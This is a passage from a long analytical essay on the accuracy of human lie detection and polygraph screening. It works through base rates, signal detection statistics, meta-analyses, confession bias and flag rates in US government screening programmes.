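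A stricter threshold does little for these judges, though it made the 90% detector's flags much more trustworthy. If 10% of statements are lies and the judges accused only 1% of truth-tellers, the bell-curve model with a d′ of 0.24 predicts that they would catch fewer than 2% of the lies, and that only 17% of their accusations would be right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold at this lie rate is about nine standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves, which in practice means never saying "lie".

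Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, two communication researchers, turned the second column of the table into a formula, which Levine calls the Park-Levine probability model:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Most people tend to judge statements true, so they are more accurate on truths than on lies, and their total accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of truths rises. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* by varying the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose with the share of truths in all three, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. The average correlation was 0.61. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the mix of truths and lies that the researchers chose accounts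 for over a third of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

We would expect a linear rise in accuracy if judges kept roughly the same threshold whatever the mix of truths and lies. If they had become much readier to say "truth" as lies became rarer, their accuracy would have climbed at an increasing rate towards the 90% or 99% that someone would score by always saying "truth". Keeping the same threshold would be a more extreme version of the sluggishness that Landy reports for human judges in general.

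### Police investigators

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, compared 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario with 20 untrained students and 20 students trained to detect deception. Each participant watched eight male suspects deny a crime that four of them had committed, judged each denial true or false, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meissner and Kassin told the investigators only that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying.

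The films came from an earlier experiment, which Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) summarise. That experiment used four mock crimes and taught some of the observers the Reid technique, a method of interviewing and interrogation popular with American police. The trained observers were less accurate but more confident than the untrained ones.

Meissner and Kassin separated discrimination from response bias. Neither training nor experience improved discrimination, but both made people more inclined to say "lie". The investigators were also more confident than the students. Meissner and Kassin worried about the effect on real cases, where an officer who is confident that a suspect is lying moves from interviewing him to interrogating him.

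A test with half lies can hide the harm that such a shift does. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 0.24 starts with a c of 0.175, close to Bond and DePaulo's average, and then training flips it to −0.175, an equal lean towards "lie":

| | Lean towards "truth" | Lean towards "lie" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 52% |
| Accuracy with 50% lies | 55% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 10% lies | 60% | 49% |

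The training seems to have had no effect in the usual laboratory test. But among 1,000 statements, 100 of which are lies, the more suspicious judge catches 14 more lies and accuses 124 more people telling the truth.

Investigators' low threshold for judging someone deceptive is defensible if most of the suspects they question are guilty. It becomes a problem if a detective also uses it to judge job applicants, or witnesses nobody has reason to suspect.

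The study could easily have missed a small benefit of experience. Each participant judged only eight men, so the 44 investigators gave 352 verdicts and the 20 untrained students gave 160. Even if we count every verdict as independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two groups is about nine percentage points either way. But larger collections of studies also show little or no benefit. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, assessed the same statements as other people, and the average difference in accuracy was practically nil. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found no significant link between accuracy and experience, education or confidence, so an agency can't find good judges by picking the confident ones.

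The evidence that experts are more suspicious is weaker. In Bond and DePaulo's comparison across different studies, experts called 52% of statements true and non-experts 56%. But when experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the gap was under two percentage points and could have been due to chance. The investigators' tendency to answer "lie" may depend on the task or on the kind of officer who takes part.

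There is also little sign that a few people are especially good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of individual judges' scores. The best judge scored about 75%, no higher than the best score expected from so many people guessing.

### Does training help?

Meissner and Kassin based their conclusion about training on only two studies, and later work is more encouraging. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations on average. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, while the 0.06 gain on truths was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

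After training, judges on average caught more lies and accepted about as many true statements as before, so their discrimination improved. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have accepted fewer true statements. The results range from a loss of 0.67 standard deviations, in the Reid experiment, to a gain of 1.42. The gain was nearly twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), which suggests that some disappointing results were not published.

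The content of the training matters most. Teaching people to analyse what a speaker says, for example whether an account has the detail and structure typical of real memories, raised accuracy by 0.65. Teaching them to watch for gestures or listen for changes in the voice raised it by 0.28, and telling judges after each verdict whether they were right raised it by 0.19. This fits the results for untrained judges. Bond and DePaulo found that people who saw a silent film of the speaker were right 50.5% of the time, essentially chance, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who did both. People who read a transcript also did better than those who saw the silent film.

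Hauch and colleagues also compared programmes that taught signs of lying with programmes that taught signs of truth. Teaching signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 and left accuracy on truths about the same. Teaching signs of truth raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25.

The second result is much better for screening because it lowers the false positive rate. Bond and DePaulo's figures can be used to convert both results roughly into percentages. Their judges called lies "lies" nine percentage points more often than they called truths "lies", and dividing nine points by a d of 0.40 gives a standard deviation of about 22 points. An average judge given lessons on lying would then have a sensitivity of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 40%. With lessons on truth, the sensitivity would be about 53% and the false positive rate about 21%. When 10% of statements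 are lies, 14% of the first judge's accusations would be right, compared with 22% of the second's.

That is nearly double the 12% for untrained judges, although almost four accusations in five would still be wrong. The estimate is also fragile because it depends on four studies, and Siegfried Sporer, an author of the meta-analysis, and his colleagues ran four of the five truth-oriented programmes in the collection. All the lessons on truth concerned the content of speech, so the benefit could have come either from looking for truth or from paying attention to words.

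Training helped about twice as much when researchers told judges the proportion of lies in advance (0.45 against 0.22). In almost every such study the proportion was half, so lies were not rare. Screeners seldom know the proportion, and often they are screening to find it out.

### Averaging over judges and statements

Most of these studies score each judge by the percentage of correct answers and compare group averages. In *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) object that this method can confuse response bias with discrimination and that it ignores important sources of variation.

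Using d′ instead removes part of the problem but creates others. A judge who sees four lies and catches all of them has a sensitivity of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Pooling everyone's verdicts before calculating d′ avoids the infinity, but makes people look worse than they are if their thresholds differ. Imagine two judges who both have a d′ of 1, one very trusting and one very suspicious:

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | d′ |
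|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting judge (c = 1) | 31% | 7% | 1 |
| Suspicious judge (c = −1) | 93% | 69% | 1 |
| Both pooled | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |

This example is deliberately extreme. If judges' thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, pooling shrinks d′ by only about a tenth. The true value behind Bond and DePaulo's 0.24 would then be about 0.27.

The result also depends on which statements the detectives judge. If one innocent suspect happens to fidget, all 44 detectives may misread him, and their 44 mistakes are only one piece of evidence about fidgeting. Adding more detectives doesn't help, because they would be judging the same suspect. A margin of error that treats the verdicts as independent, like the nine points above, is therefore too small.

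Zloteanu and Vuorre's remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression fitted to every single verdict that estimates the average effects and the variation around them together. In its simplest form it is

z(chance of a "lie" verdict) = −c + d′ × x + judge effect + statement effect

where x is ½ for a lie and −½ for a truth. Without the last two terms, this is ordinary signal detection theory: putting in x = ½ gives the sensitivity, and x = −½ gives the false positive rate. The judge effect is how much more suspicious than average this judge is, and the statement effect is how much more deceptive than average this statement seems. A researcher can also let d′ differ between judges, or add a term for training to see whether it changes c, d′ or both. The model pulls extreme scores towards the average, so a judge who catches four lies out of four gets a high d′ instead of an infinite one.

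Reanalysing the older studies with signal detection measures would probably not change their conclusions about discrimination much. Across Bond and DePaulo's groups, percent correct and d′ correlate at 0.988, mainly because half the statements were lies in nearly all the studies. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 experiments with 32,776 verdicts and also found an almost perfect correlation. But the raw and signal detection measures of bias diverged, so claims that a group is biased towards "lie" or "truth" depend more on the method of analysis than claims about discrimination do.

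### Transparent liars

The assumption of two equally wide bell curves matters more when lies are rare. Judges would produce exactly the rates Bond and DePaulo found, without that assumption, if 14.5% of liars gave themselves away so plainly that every judge spotted them and the other 85.5% were indistinguishable from honest people. The judges would guess about everyone except the plain liars, and say "lie" 38.7% of the time. Their sensitivity would then be 14.5% + (85.5% × 38.7%), or 47.6%, and their false positive rate would be 38.7%.

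Experiments in which half the statements are lies and judges must give a verdict on each one cannot distinguish between the two accounts, but the accounts have opposite implications for screening. On the bell-curve account, even strict judges are wrong in most of their accusations when lies are rare. On the other account, judges who stopped guessing and accused only the obvious liars would catch one lie in seven and never accuse an honest person.

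The second account is surely too generous. Bond and DePaulo cite the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that no sign of deceit is foolproof, and if even 1% of honest people behaved like the plain liars, then with one lie in 100 statements, about seven accusations in eight would be wrong. An account in between is still possible, in which lies vary more than truths and a few are unusually easy to spot. To test this, researchers would need judges to rate their suspicion on a scale, and enough honest speakers to show how often one gets a very high rating. A typical study has eight true statements. Showing them to more judges gives a better estimate of how those eight speakers come across, but doesn't show how often honest people look very suspicious.

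### From the laboratory to rare lies

People can't be judging 39% of true statements to be lies in daily life, or they would constantly be accusing honest friends. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people normally accept much of what they hear without reflection, whereas in an experiment they have to consider whether every statement is a lie. The laboratory threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many people a screener would flag. It has less effect on the share of flags that would be correct, at least in the bell-curve model, where, if 10% of statements are lies, lowering the false positive rate from 39% to 1% raises that share only from 12% to 17%.

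Discrimination may also be better or worse outside the laboratory. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges told lies from truths somewhat more easily when the motivation was strong. Bond and DePaulo found no such advantage when they compared across studies, but judges called fewer statements true when speakers were motivated (53% against 57%). They think fear of being disbelieved makes people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. Nearly everyone in a screening interview is honest and has a job or a clearance to lose, so this effect would fall mostly on honest people.

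Liars in experiments also differ from liars outside them. In an experiment the researcher assigns the lies, so good and bad liars are equally likely to get them. Outside, people can decide whether to lie. Bond and DePaulo point out that they can also choose where, and should prefer settings in which others are most trusting. People who expect to be caught may keep quiet or tell the truth, which would leave a smaller and more skilful group of liars than any laboratory sample. To study such lies, researchers have to observe real suspects or employees, and then they cannot be certain who lied.

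## Polygraph validation studies and the error rates they supply

Researchers have studied the polygraph by telling volunteers to lie and by examining the charts of real suspects. Most of their studies use the comparison question test, the most common kind of polygraph examination, in which an examiner compares a person's physical reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Comparison questions are about vaguer misdeeds, such as whether the person has ever stolen anything, and the examiner words them so that nearly everyone lies or feels unsure when answering. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to the comparison questions. A critic in CREST's debate *The Polygraph* objects that asking a man if he murdered his wife produces a strong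 reaction whether or not he did.

The same critic approves of the concealed information test, which looks for signs that someone recognises details of a crime. The examiner might ask how the victim died and read out six possible answers. An innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most to the right answer, and a one in 36 chance of doing so on two such questions. But the examiner needs a known crime with details that only the culprit would remember, so the test can't help an agency find out whether any employee has ever passed on a secret.

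### Assigned guilt and confessed guilt

In a typical laboratory study, the researcher has some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as stealing money from an office, and an examiner tests both the guilty and the innocent volunteers. The researcher knows for certain who is guilty, but the volunteers have little to lose by failing the test. The National Research Council found only one such study in which the result mattered to the volunteers' lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

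In a field study, the researcher selects old charts from police cases that a confession or other strong evidence later settled, and usually has someone who doesn't know the outcome rescore the charts. These suspects had a great deal to lose. But the ground truth is less certain, and the settled cases may differ from the unsettled ones.

The National Research Council found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy. Only 57 had usable figures and met its minimum standards, which included independent evidence of who had lied and scoring by someone who didn't know the truth. They supplied 59 sets of data:

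| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 52 | 7 |
| Polygraph tests | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median A | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of A | half between 0.81 and 0.91 | 0.71 to 0.999 |

### From three outcomes to an ROC curve

Most studies reported only how many people failed, passed or had an inconclusive result. Here is an invented study of that kind:

| | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
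| 50 guilty | 38 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 innocent | 5 | 9 | 36 |

If we count inconclusive results as passes, the sensitivity is 76% and the false positive rate is 10%. If we count them as fails, the figures are 88% and 28%. These are two points on the ROC curve. If we join them to each other and to the corners of the graph with straight lines, the area under the lines is 0.86, the same as in the median laboratory study.

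The National Research Council's committee used this straight-line method when a study had too few results in some category to fit the bell-curve model. A smooth curve lies above the straight lines, so it gives a higher A. The committee guessed that using smooth curves for every study would have raised the median A by 0.02 or 0.03 for laboratory studies and by perhaps 0.01 for field studies.

Among studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%, and the committee could not explain most of the variation. The median A was 0.94 in studies from before 1980, 0.86 in those from the 1980s and 0.85 in later ones, which counts against the claim that older studies understate the accuracy of modern polygraphs.

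The studies are also far too small to establish the low false positive rates that screening requires. The median laboratory dataset had 48 people. If half were innocent, a single mistake would change the measured false positive rate by four percentage points. The field study with the A of 0.999 was a doctoral dissertation by the president of a polygraph company, on a version of the test that he had developed. It covered 122 tests, seven of them inconclusive, and reported no errors. Even if the other 115 people had all been innocent, a test with a true false positive rate of 2.6% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them. If one employee in 1,000 were a spy and the test caught every spy, a 2.6% false positive rate would still mean that about 26 loyal employees failed for each spy caught.

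### Why the committee thought these figures too high

Higher stakes could make the polygraph either more or less accurate. A guilty suspect who fears prison may react more strongly to the relevant questions, but so may an innocent one who fears a false accusation. The National Research Council considered both possibilities and found too little evidence to decide between them.

It relied more on the history of medical tests, which seldom work as well in general use as they did in early trials, where technicians are expert and patients have clear-cut disease. Laboratory polygraph studies have similar advantages, including well-trained examiners and a crime that happened minutes earlier. Their volunteers also have no training in countermeasures, such as deliberately changing one's breathing, whereas a spy might well have some. In the field, examiners usually know something about the evidence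 before they start, and their expectations may affect how they run the test.

The committee concluded that the range of 0.81 to 0.91 probably overstates the accuracy of real tests about specific incidents.

### Confession bias

Confessions cause a further problem in field studies, because examiners commonly interrogate people who fail. The National Research Council imagined a city with 300 guilty suspects, 200 of whom fail the polygraph, so the true sensitivity is 67%. Of those who fail, 30% (60 people) confess, compared with 10% (10 people) of those who pass. A researcher who studies only the cases confirmed by confession finds that 60 of 70 liars failed, and reports a sensitivity of 86%.

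The bias has a simple form in odds:

measured odds of failing = true odds of failing × (confession rate after a fail ÷ confession rate after a pass)

In the example, the ratio rises from 2:1 to 6:1. If the police interrogate only people who fail, and nobody else confesses, the ten liars who passed also disappear from the sample, and the measured sensitivity is 100% whatever the true figure is.

Innocent people can drop out of the sample in a similar way, and this distorts the screening estimates more. Suppose the true false positive rate is 20%, but innocent people who fail are only a third as likely to be cleared later as those who pass, perhaps because the police stop looking for anyone else. The measured false positive rate is then 7.7%. If one person in 1,000 is lying, this rate and the biased detection rate of 86% imply that about 90 honest people fail for each liar caught, when the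 true number is about 300.

In the worst case, a coin toss can look perfectly accurate. Suppose police have two suspects for each of 400 burglaries, one of them guilty. They test one suspect by tossing a coin, and test the other only if the first passes. They interrogate anyone who fails, and guilty people always confess while innocent people never do. On average, this settles 150 burglaries. All 150 confirmed burglars failed the test, and all 50 innocent suspects tested in those cases passed. The coin's mistakes are all in the 250 unsolved cases.

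In real investigations, some confirmations come from evidence independent of the polygraph. But the field studies generally didn't report whether a confession came during the examination or because of it, so nobody can calculate the size of the bias.

### Inconclusive results

Leaving out inconclusive results also makes a test look more accurate. Among people with a definite result in the invented study above, 38 of the 44 guilty people failed and 36 of the 41 innocent people passed, so a researcher could report 87% accuracy. If an agency had 10 spies among 10,000 employees, about 1,000 loyal employees would fail the same test and another 1,800 would get an inconclusive result. The number under suspicion would then depend on how the agency treated those 1,800.

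Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, found that innocent people were more likely than guilty ones to get an inconclusive result (18.3% versus 10% in 11 studies of about average accuracy). An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Yet according to testimony they describe from a 2016 criminal case, the FBI treated it as a sign of deception because the bureau cared much more about missing liars than about accusing honest people. Honts had earlier calculated that 83% of innocent people tested under this policy would be false positives and face interrogation.

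### Studies that imitate screening

All 57 studies in the committee's review asked people about a specific incident. Only four simulated screening, by having volunteers commit an assigned misdeed and then asking them general questions. General relevant questions resemble comparison questions, so reactions to the two should be harder to tell apart.

One of the four studies evaluated the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department used on its employees. The test had an A of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. But the National Research Council pointed out that the researchers had told the guilty volunteers to confess as soon as the examiner accused them. If someone who failed did not confess, the examiner knew at once that the result was wrong and could look for a reason to remove that person from the study. Nobody looked for reasons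 to remove the guilty people who failed, so the measured false positive rate was too low by an unknown amount.

In several simulations, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. An investigator who follows up on the wrong answer may get a confession to something trivial and stop investigating.

The committee found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests on applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The study gave an A of 0.81, although it didn't meet the committee's minimum standards. The questions covered matters such as bankruptcies, convictions and recent marijuana use, all far more common than spying.

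### Later assessments

Critics and supporters of the polygraph still disagree about its accuracy. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the studies published since the committee's report and concluded that their quality had changed little. They accept that the test does better than chance but consider its error rate unknown.

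Honts and colleagues combined 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. Fifty-nine of the datasets were too recent for the committee to have seen. Their main result is equivalent to an A of 0.91. They also report an average sensitivity of 87.9% and an average false positive rate of 15.7%, but they doubt these averages are legitimate, because the studies used different thresholds.

They found a stronger relationship between test results and guilt in field studies (a correlation of 0.76) than in experiments (0.64), and a stronger one when people had more at stake. They take this as evidence that laboratory studies, if anything, underestimate the polygraph's accuracy. But confession bias would also make the polygraph look more accurate in field studies, and nearly all the datasets in their highest-stakes category come from field studies. Among experiments alone, those that offered an incentive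 did only slightly better than those that didn't (0.66 against 0.61), and the difference could have been due to chance.

The best reply to the charge of confession bias comes from two field studies that used an algorithm on paired tests, instead of confessions, to work out who was guilty. Their correlations, 0.72 and 0.80, were no lower than those in the other studies. This is some evidence against a very large bias, but two studies are few, and critics dispute the method.

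The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, commissioned *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011). The survey combined 38 studies and found 86.9% accuracy, excluding the 12.8% of results that were inconclusive. Single-issue tests were 89% accurate, and tests that covered several issues, as screening tests often do, were 85% accurate. However, the survey included a technique only if its studies averaged at least 80% accuracy, which made a low overall figure nearly impossible.

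The survey describes other weaknesses, including reliance on confessions. Its averages exclude two techniques with 99.4% accuracy, partly because their developers had taken part in the supporting studies. In one study of 12 people, the researchers reported perfect accuracy after removing from the results an innocent participant who had confessed.

### What the dispute means for screening

The table applies both sides' figures to a group in which half the people are lying and to one in which 1 person in 1,000 is lying. It assumes that the association's percentages apply equally to liars and honest people. The rows that start from a value of A use the bell-curve model, with the threshold set to make both error rates equal. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argue that nobody knows the error rate, so the last row uses an A of 0.70, near the bottom of the range for most laboratory studies.

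| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Failed tests that are right, half lying | Honest people failed per liar caught, 1 in 1,000 lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gougler and colleagues, single issue | 89% | 11% | 89% | 123 |
| Gougler and colleagues, several issues | 85% | 15% | 85% | 176 |
| Honts and colleagues, averages | 88% | 16% | 85% | 178 |
| National Research Council, median laboratory A of 0.86 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 286 |
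| Sceptical case, A of 0.70 | 64% | 36% | 64% | 551 |

The dispute matters in a criminal court. If half the suspects are guilty, innocent people make up one in nine of those who fail the test on the most favourable figures, and more than one in three on the sceptical ones. Even one in nine leaves room for doubt, and *Lie Detection*, a review of many methods, puts the rates at which people can detect lies well below the criminal standard of proof.

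The dispute hardly matters for screening at these thresholds, because in every row more than 99% of the people who fail are honest. Honts and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They left broad pre-employment screening tests out of their analysis, acknowledge that spies are likely to be very rare among employees, and compare the polygraph with unaided human judgement only at base rates of 1% or more.

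The two sides' figures differ more at a strict threshold. If an agency sets the threshold to catch only a fifth of liars, the bell-curve model predicts that about 15 honest people will fail for each liar caught if A is 0.91, and about 280 if A is 0.70. The prediction of 15 requires a false positive rate of 0.3%, which is too low for any of these studies to confirm. The association's survey contains 1,708 tests of people confirmed as truthful, divided among 14 techniques, so at that rate the expected number of false positives for a typical technique is less than one.

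## What the records of real screening programmes show

Agencies that screen people run far more tests than any validation study, but they seldom find out who was lying. They can still calculate the flag rate, which is the share of people flagged, rightly or wrongly. When liars are rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, but it gives almost no information about sensitivity.

In fiscal year 2001, for example, the US military tested 8,784 people on espionage, sabotage, terrorism and related matters. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Polygraph Report to Congress*, 290 of them (3.3%) showed significant responses, volunteered relevant information, or both. If one in 1,000 was a spy, the group included about nine spies. A test that caught all nine would have flagged only nine more people than a test that caught none. A count of 290 typically varies by about 17 in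 either direction by chance, so nobody could use the total to tell which of the two tests had been given.

### From flag rate to sensitivity

The National Research Council avoided this problem by assuming a value of A. If 3% of honest people fail, the threshold must be 1.88 standard deviations above their average score. With A at 0.90, that threshold is 0.07 standard deviations above the spies' average score, so the test catches about 47% of spies (the committee's figure is 48%). With A at 0.80, it is 0.69 standard deviations above the spies' average, and the test catches about 25%.

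If only 1% of people fail, the threshold rises to 2.33 and the two figures fall to 30% and 13%. The FBI's results match this case. In April 2002 the bureau's director told the New York Times that fewer than 1% of the 700 staff tested after the Hanssen case, or fewer than seven people, had results that examiners could not resolve. The CIA's "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases" can't be converted to a rate without the number of officers tested, which is not given. Three hundred cases would be a flag rate of 3% among 10,000 officers and 1% among 30,000.

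### Which people count as flagged

The Department of Defense's breakdown of its 290 cases suggests that examiners don't simply read a score off the chart and flag everyone above a threshold, as the calculation assumes. Of the 290 people, 262 made admissions and then satisfied the examiner in further testing. Another 26 made admissions but still appeared deceptive when retested. That leaves two people, so at most two in 8,784 reacted strongly and admitted nothing.

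This number is remarkably small for an imperfect test. If examiners had flagged people on the chart alone, they would have flagged many honest people who reacted by chance and had nothing to confess. Perhaps examiners could get an admission out of almost anyone who reacted, since most people with a security clearance have broken some rule. Or they may have tended to treat a reaction as significant only if an admission followed. Either way, 3.3% is closer to a confession rate than to the machine's false positive rate.

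Most of the admissions were about taking classified material home or having unauthorized contact with foreigners. One woman who carried documents between Charlottesville and Washington used to leave them in the boot of her car while she had lunch. By the time of the report, 271 of the 290 had received a favourable decision, 19 cases were pending, and nobody had lost access to secrets because of the test.

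If we count as flagged only the 26 who still seemed deceptive and the two unexplained cases, the flag rate falls to 0.3% and the estimated sensitivity falls with it:

| Who counts as flagged | Flag rate | Spies caught if A = 0.90 | If A = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, all 290 | about 3% | 47% | 25% |
| FBI, unresolved cases | under 1% | under 30% | under 13% |
| Defense, the 28 not resolved by retesting | 0.3% | 18% | 6% |

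The lower rows also depend on what happens between the first polygraph chart and the final verdict. An investigator who checks bank records might catch spies whom the polygraph would miss, which would make A higher for the whole process than for the test alone. If the follow-up is another polygraph test, repeated until the employee passes, liars also get more chances to pass.

The department defends the tests by saying they uncover things other methods miss. It pointed out that security staff had already interviewed and investigated everyone in its published examples without learning what those people later told the examiner. These examples are evidence that the interview elicits admissions, but they don't help establish how many spies passed.

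### A larger count from 2010–2011

A later study, written by contractors for the Department of Defense (2011), covered all nine of the department's polygraph programmes. Between May 2010 and April 2011 they gave 41,057 screening tests, of which about 94% ended with no significant response. The other 6%, roughly 2,500 tests, ended with either a significant response or no opinion. That rate is nearly double the 2001 rate, but the two are hard to compare because the earlier figure left out the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites.

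Admissions were more common than failed tests, which means many people must have admitted something and still ended up passing, as most of the 290 did in 2001. Over five months, NSA examiners obtained 1,555 admissions, a rate of 20.7%. Of these, 1,470 concerned general suitability for the job, such as undetected crimes, and 85 concerned counterintelligence. The other programmes had an admission rate of about 12%. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Intel Agencies Stand By Polygraph Procedures* (2012) gives 3,903 admissions of misconduct from the same study, or one for every ten or eleven screening tests. That rate is lower than the other two, presumably because the counts use different definitions.

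The NSA was the only one of these agencies allowed to ask applicants whether they had falsified their security forms. Its higher admission rate probably reflects the broader questioning at least as much as any skill at detecting lies, since hiding an arrest is more common than meeting a foreign intelligence officer.

The contractors thought that very few failed or undecided tests ended without an admission, but the programmes' databases didn't contain the exact number. An analyst would want that number most, because the people who react but admit nothing include both honest employees who were wrongly flagged and any spies who withstand questioning.

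According to the study, these people received a conditional clearance at the intelligence agencies and kept their access to secrets if investigators found nothing else against them. Months often passed between polygraph tests. In most of the files that the contractors sampled, investigators had done little beyond interviews, and the contractors found no sign that anyone had monitored the employees' computer use. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) also describes repeated testing or conditional access as the usual outcome.

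Responding to a failed test mainly with another polygraph is easier on honest employees than the suspensions at the CIA, but it does little to find a spy. The National Research Council had advised that a failed test should lead to a detailed follow-up. The contractors recommended that the department set standards for handling such cases.

They still judged the polygraph very favourably overall, calling it a valuable tool and reporting that practically every agency they visited could describe cases in which it had been the key to resolving a serious problem. They also cited earlier Defense research in which three ordinary sources (the security form, an interview and a credit check) had identified 87% to 95% of potential problem cases. If those figures are right, the polygraph's own contribution is limited to the remaining 5% to 13%, plus any cases that none of the sources found.

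### The Energy Department after 2003

The Energy Department began in 1999 with about 800 employees in high-risk programmes. Congress then expanded the requirement twice, and after 2003 the department reduced it again. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures:

| Date | Plan | Employees covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | Keep the existing screening programme | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Screen only those with regular access to the most sensitive information | About 4,500 |
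| January 2005 | Add random tests for a second group | About 6,000 eligible, a small share tested each year |
| October 2006 | Test only on one of five specified grounds | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007 |

These are the numbers of people due for testing, not of people who failed. At a flag rate of 3%, cutting the number tested from 20,000 to 2,250 would reduce the flags from about 600 to about 70. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the larger group contains about 20 spies and the smaller one about two. The department would therefore avoid nearly nine-tenths of the false alarms, but only by leaving about 18 of the 20 spies untested.

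To test as many spies as before, the department would have to choose people among whom spies were about nine times as common. Besides hidden foreign dealings and random selection, the grounds for testing include the investigation of a specific incident, which probably also raises the base rate. The other two grounds apply when an employee is going to work with or for another agency that requires a test, which is no reason to suspect that employee. How much the new rule improved the odds depends on how many of the 2,000 to 2,500 tests fell under each ground.

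The department said the change brought its practice into line with that of the intelligence agencies and with the National Research Council's advice. When it started the programme, it had also argued that a polygraph test could speed up interim clearances and give employees under suspicion a quick way to settle the matter. A test can do both without catching a spy, but clearing people quickly is safe only if passing is evidence that they are not spies.

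### Applicants at the border agency

Flag rates for job applicants are far higher. According to Fox News, the Associated Press found in 2017 that about two-thirds of applicants to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, failed the polygraph, and that failure rates at the FBI and the Secret Service were about half that. More recently, FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes* reported that CBP's pass rate had risen from 25% to 40%, drawing on work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

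If nearly all of these people were honest, a failure rate of two-thirds would put the border agency's threshold 0.4 standard deviations below the average honest score, and the Defense Department's 3% rate would put its threshold 1.9 above. The two thresholds would be 2.3 standard deviations apart, which is more than the gap between spies and loyal employees in the committee's optimistic example.

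The supposition is surely wrong for applicants, some of whom will have used drugs or committed crimes they would rather not mention, so the flag rate can't be read as a false positive rate. A failure rate of two-thirds could come from many dishonest applicants, a very low threshold for failing people, or both. CBP could also have raised its pass rate from 25% to 40% by moving the threshold 0.4 standard deviations, without getting any better at telling honest applicants from liars.

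### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

The most recent federal figures come from searches for people who leaked to the press. In spring 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team gave polygraph tests to people around him over several weeks, until the White House stopped the tests. In *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House*, Lamothe and Nakashima mention one inconclusive result, for a senior aide, but give no total. The Pentagon declined to comment on what it called an ongoing investigation.

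Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that in August 2026 investigators asked about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff whether they had given journalists classified information, including details of munitions shortages. The Joint Staff has between 1,500 and 2,000 members. Sources told CBS News that everyone tested passed the questions about leaks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Furious Over Munitions Leaks, Pentagon Subjects Dozens Of Joint Staff*. The Pentagon said it takes leaks seriously but would not discuss the case further.

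Fifty passes out of 50 do provide some information about the threshold. If each honest person had a 10% chance of failing, all 50 would pass less than 1% of the time. With a 6% chance, all 50 would pass about one time in 20, so the false positive rate was probably below 6%. On the bell-curve model, a test with a rate that low catches at most about 60% of leakers if A is 0.90 and 36% if A is 0.80. A leaker among the 50 would therefore have had a good chance of passing. This estimate is rough because it relies on anonymous sources and "passed" may describe the outcome after several attempts.

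### Behaviour detection at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at American airports, screened far more people than any polygraph programme. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched passengers queuing at checkpoints and added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. The list had more than 90 indicators, and a version that The Intercept published in 2015 included exaggerated yawning and excessive throat clearing. Officers sent passengers with enough points for extra screening and questioning, and referred those who still seemed suspicious to the police.

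GAO reported these figures in 2010, for the period from May 2004 to August 2008:

| Stage | Passengers | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Boarded at airports with SPOT | About 2 billion | |
| Referred for extra screening | 151,943 | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Referred to police | 14,104 | 9.3% |
| Arrested | 1,083 | 7.7% |

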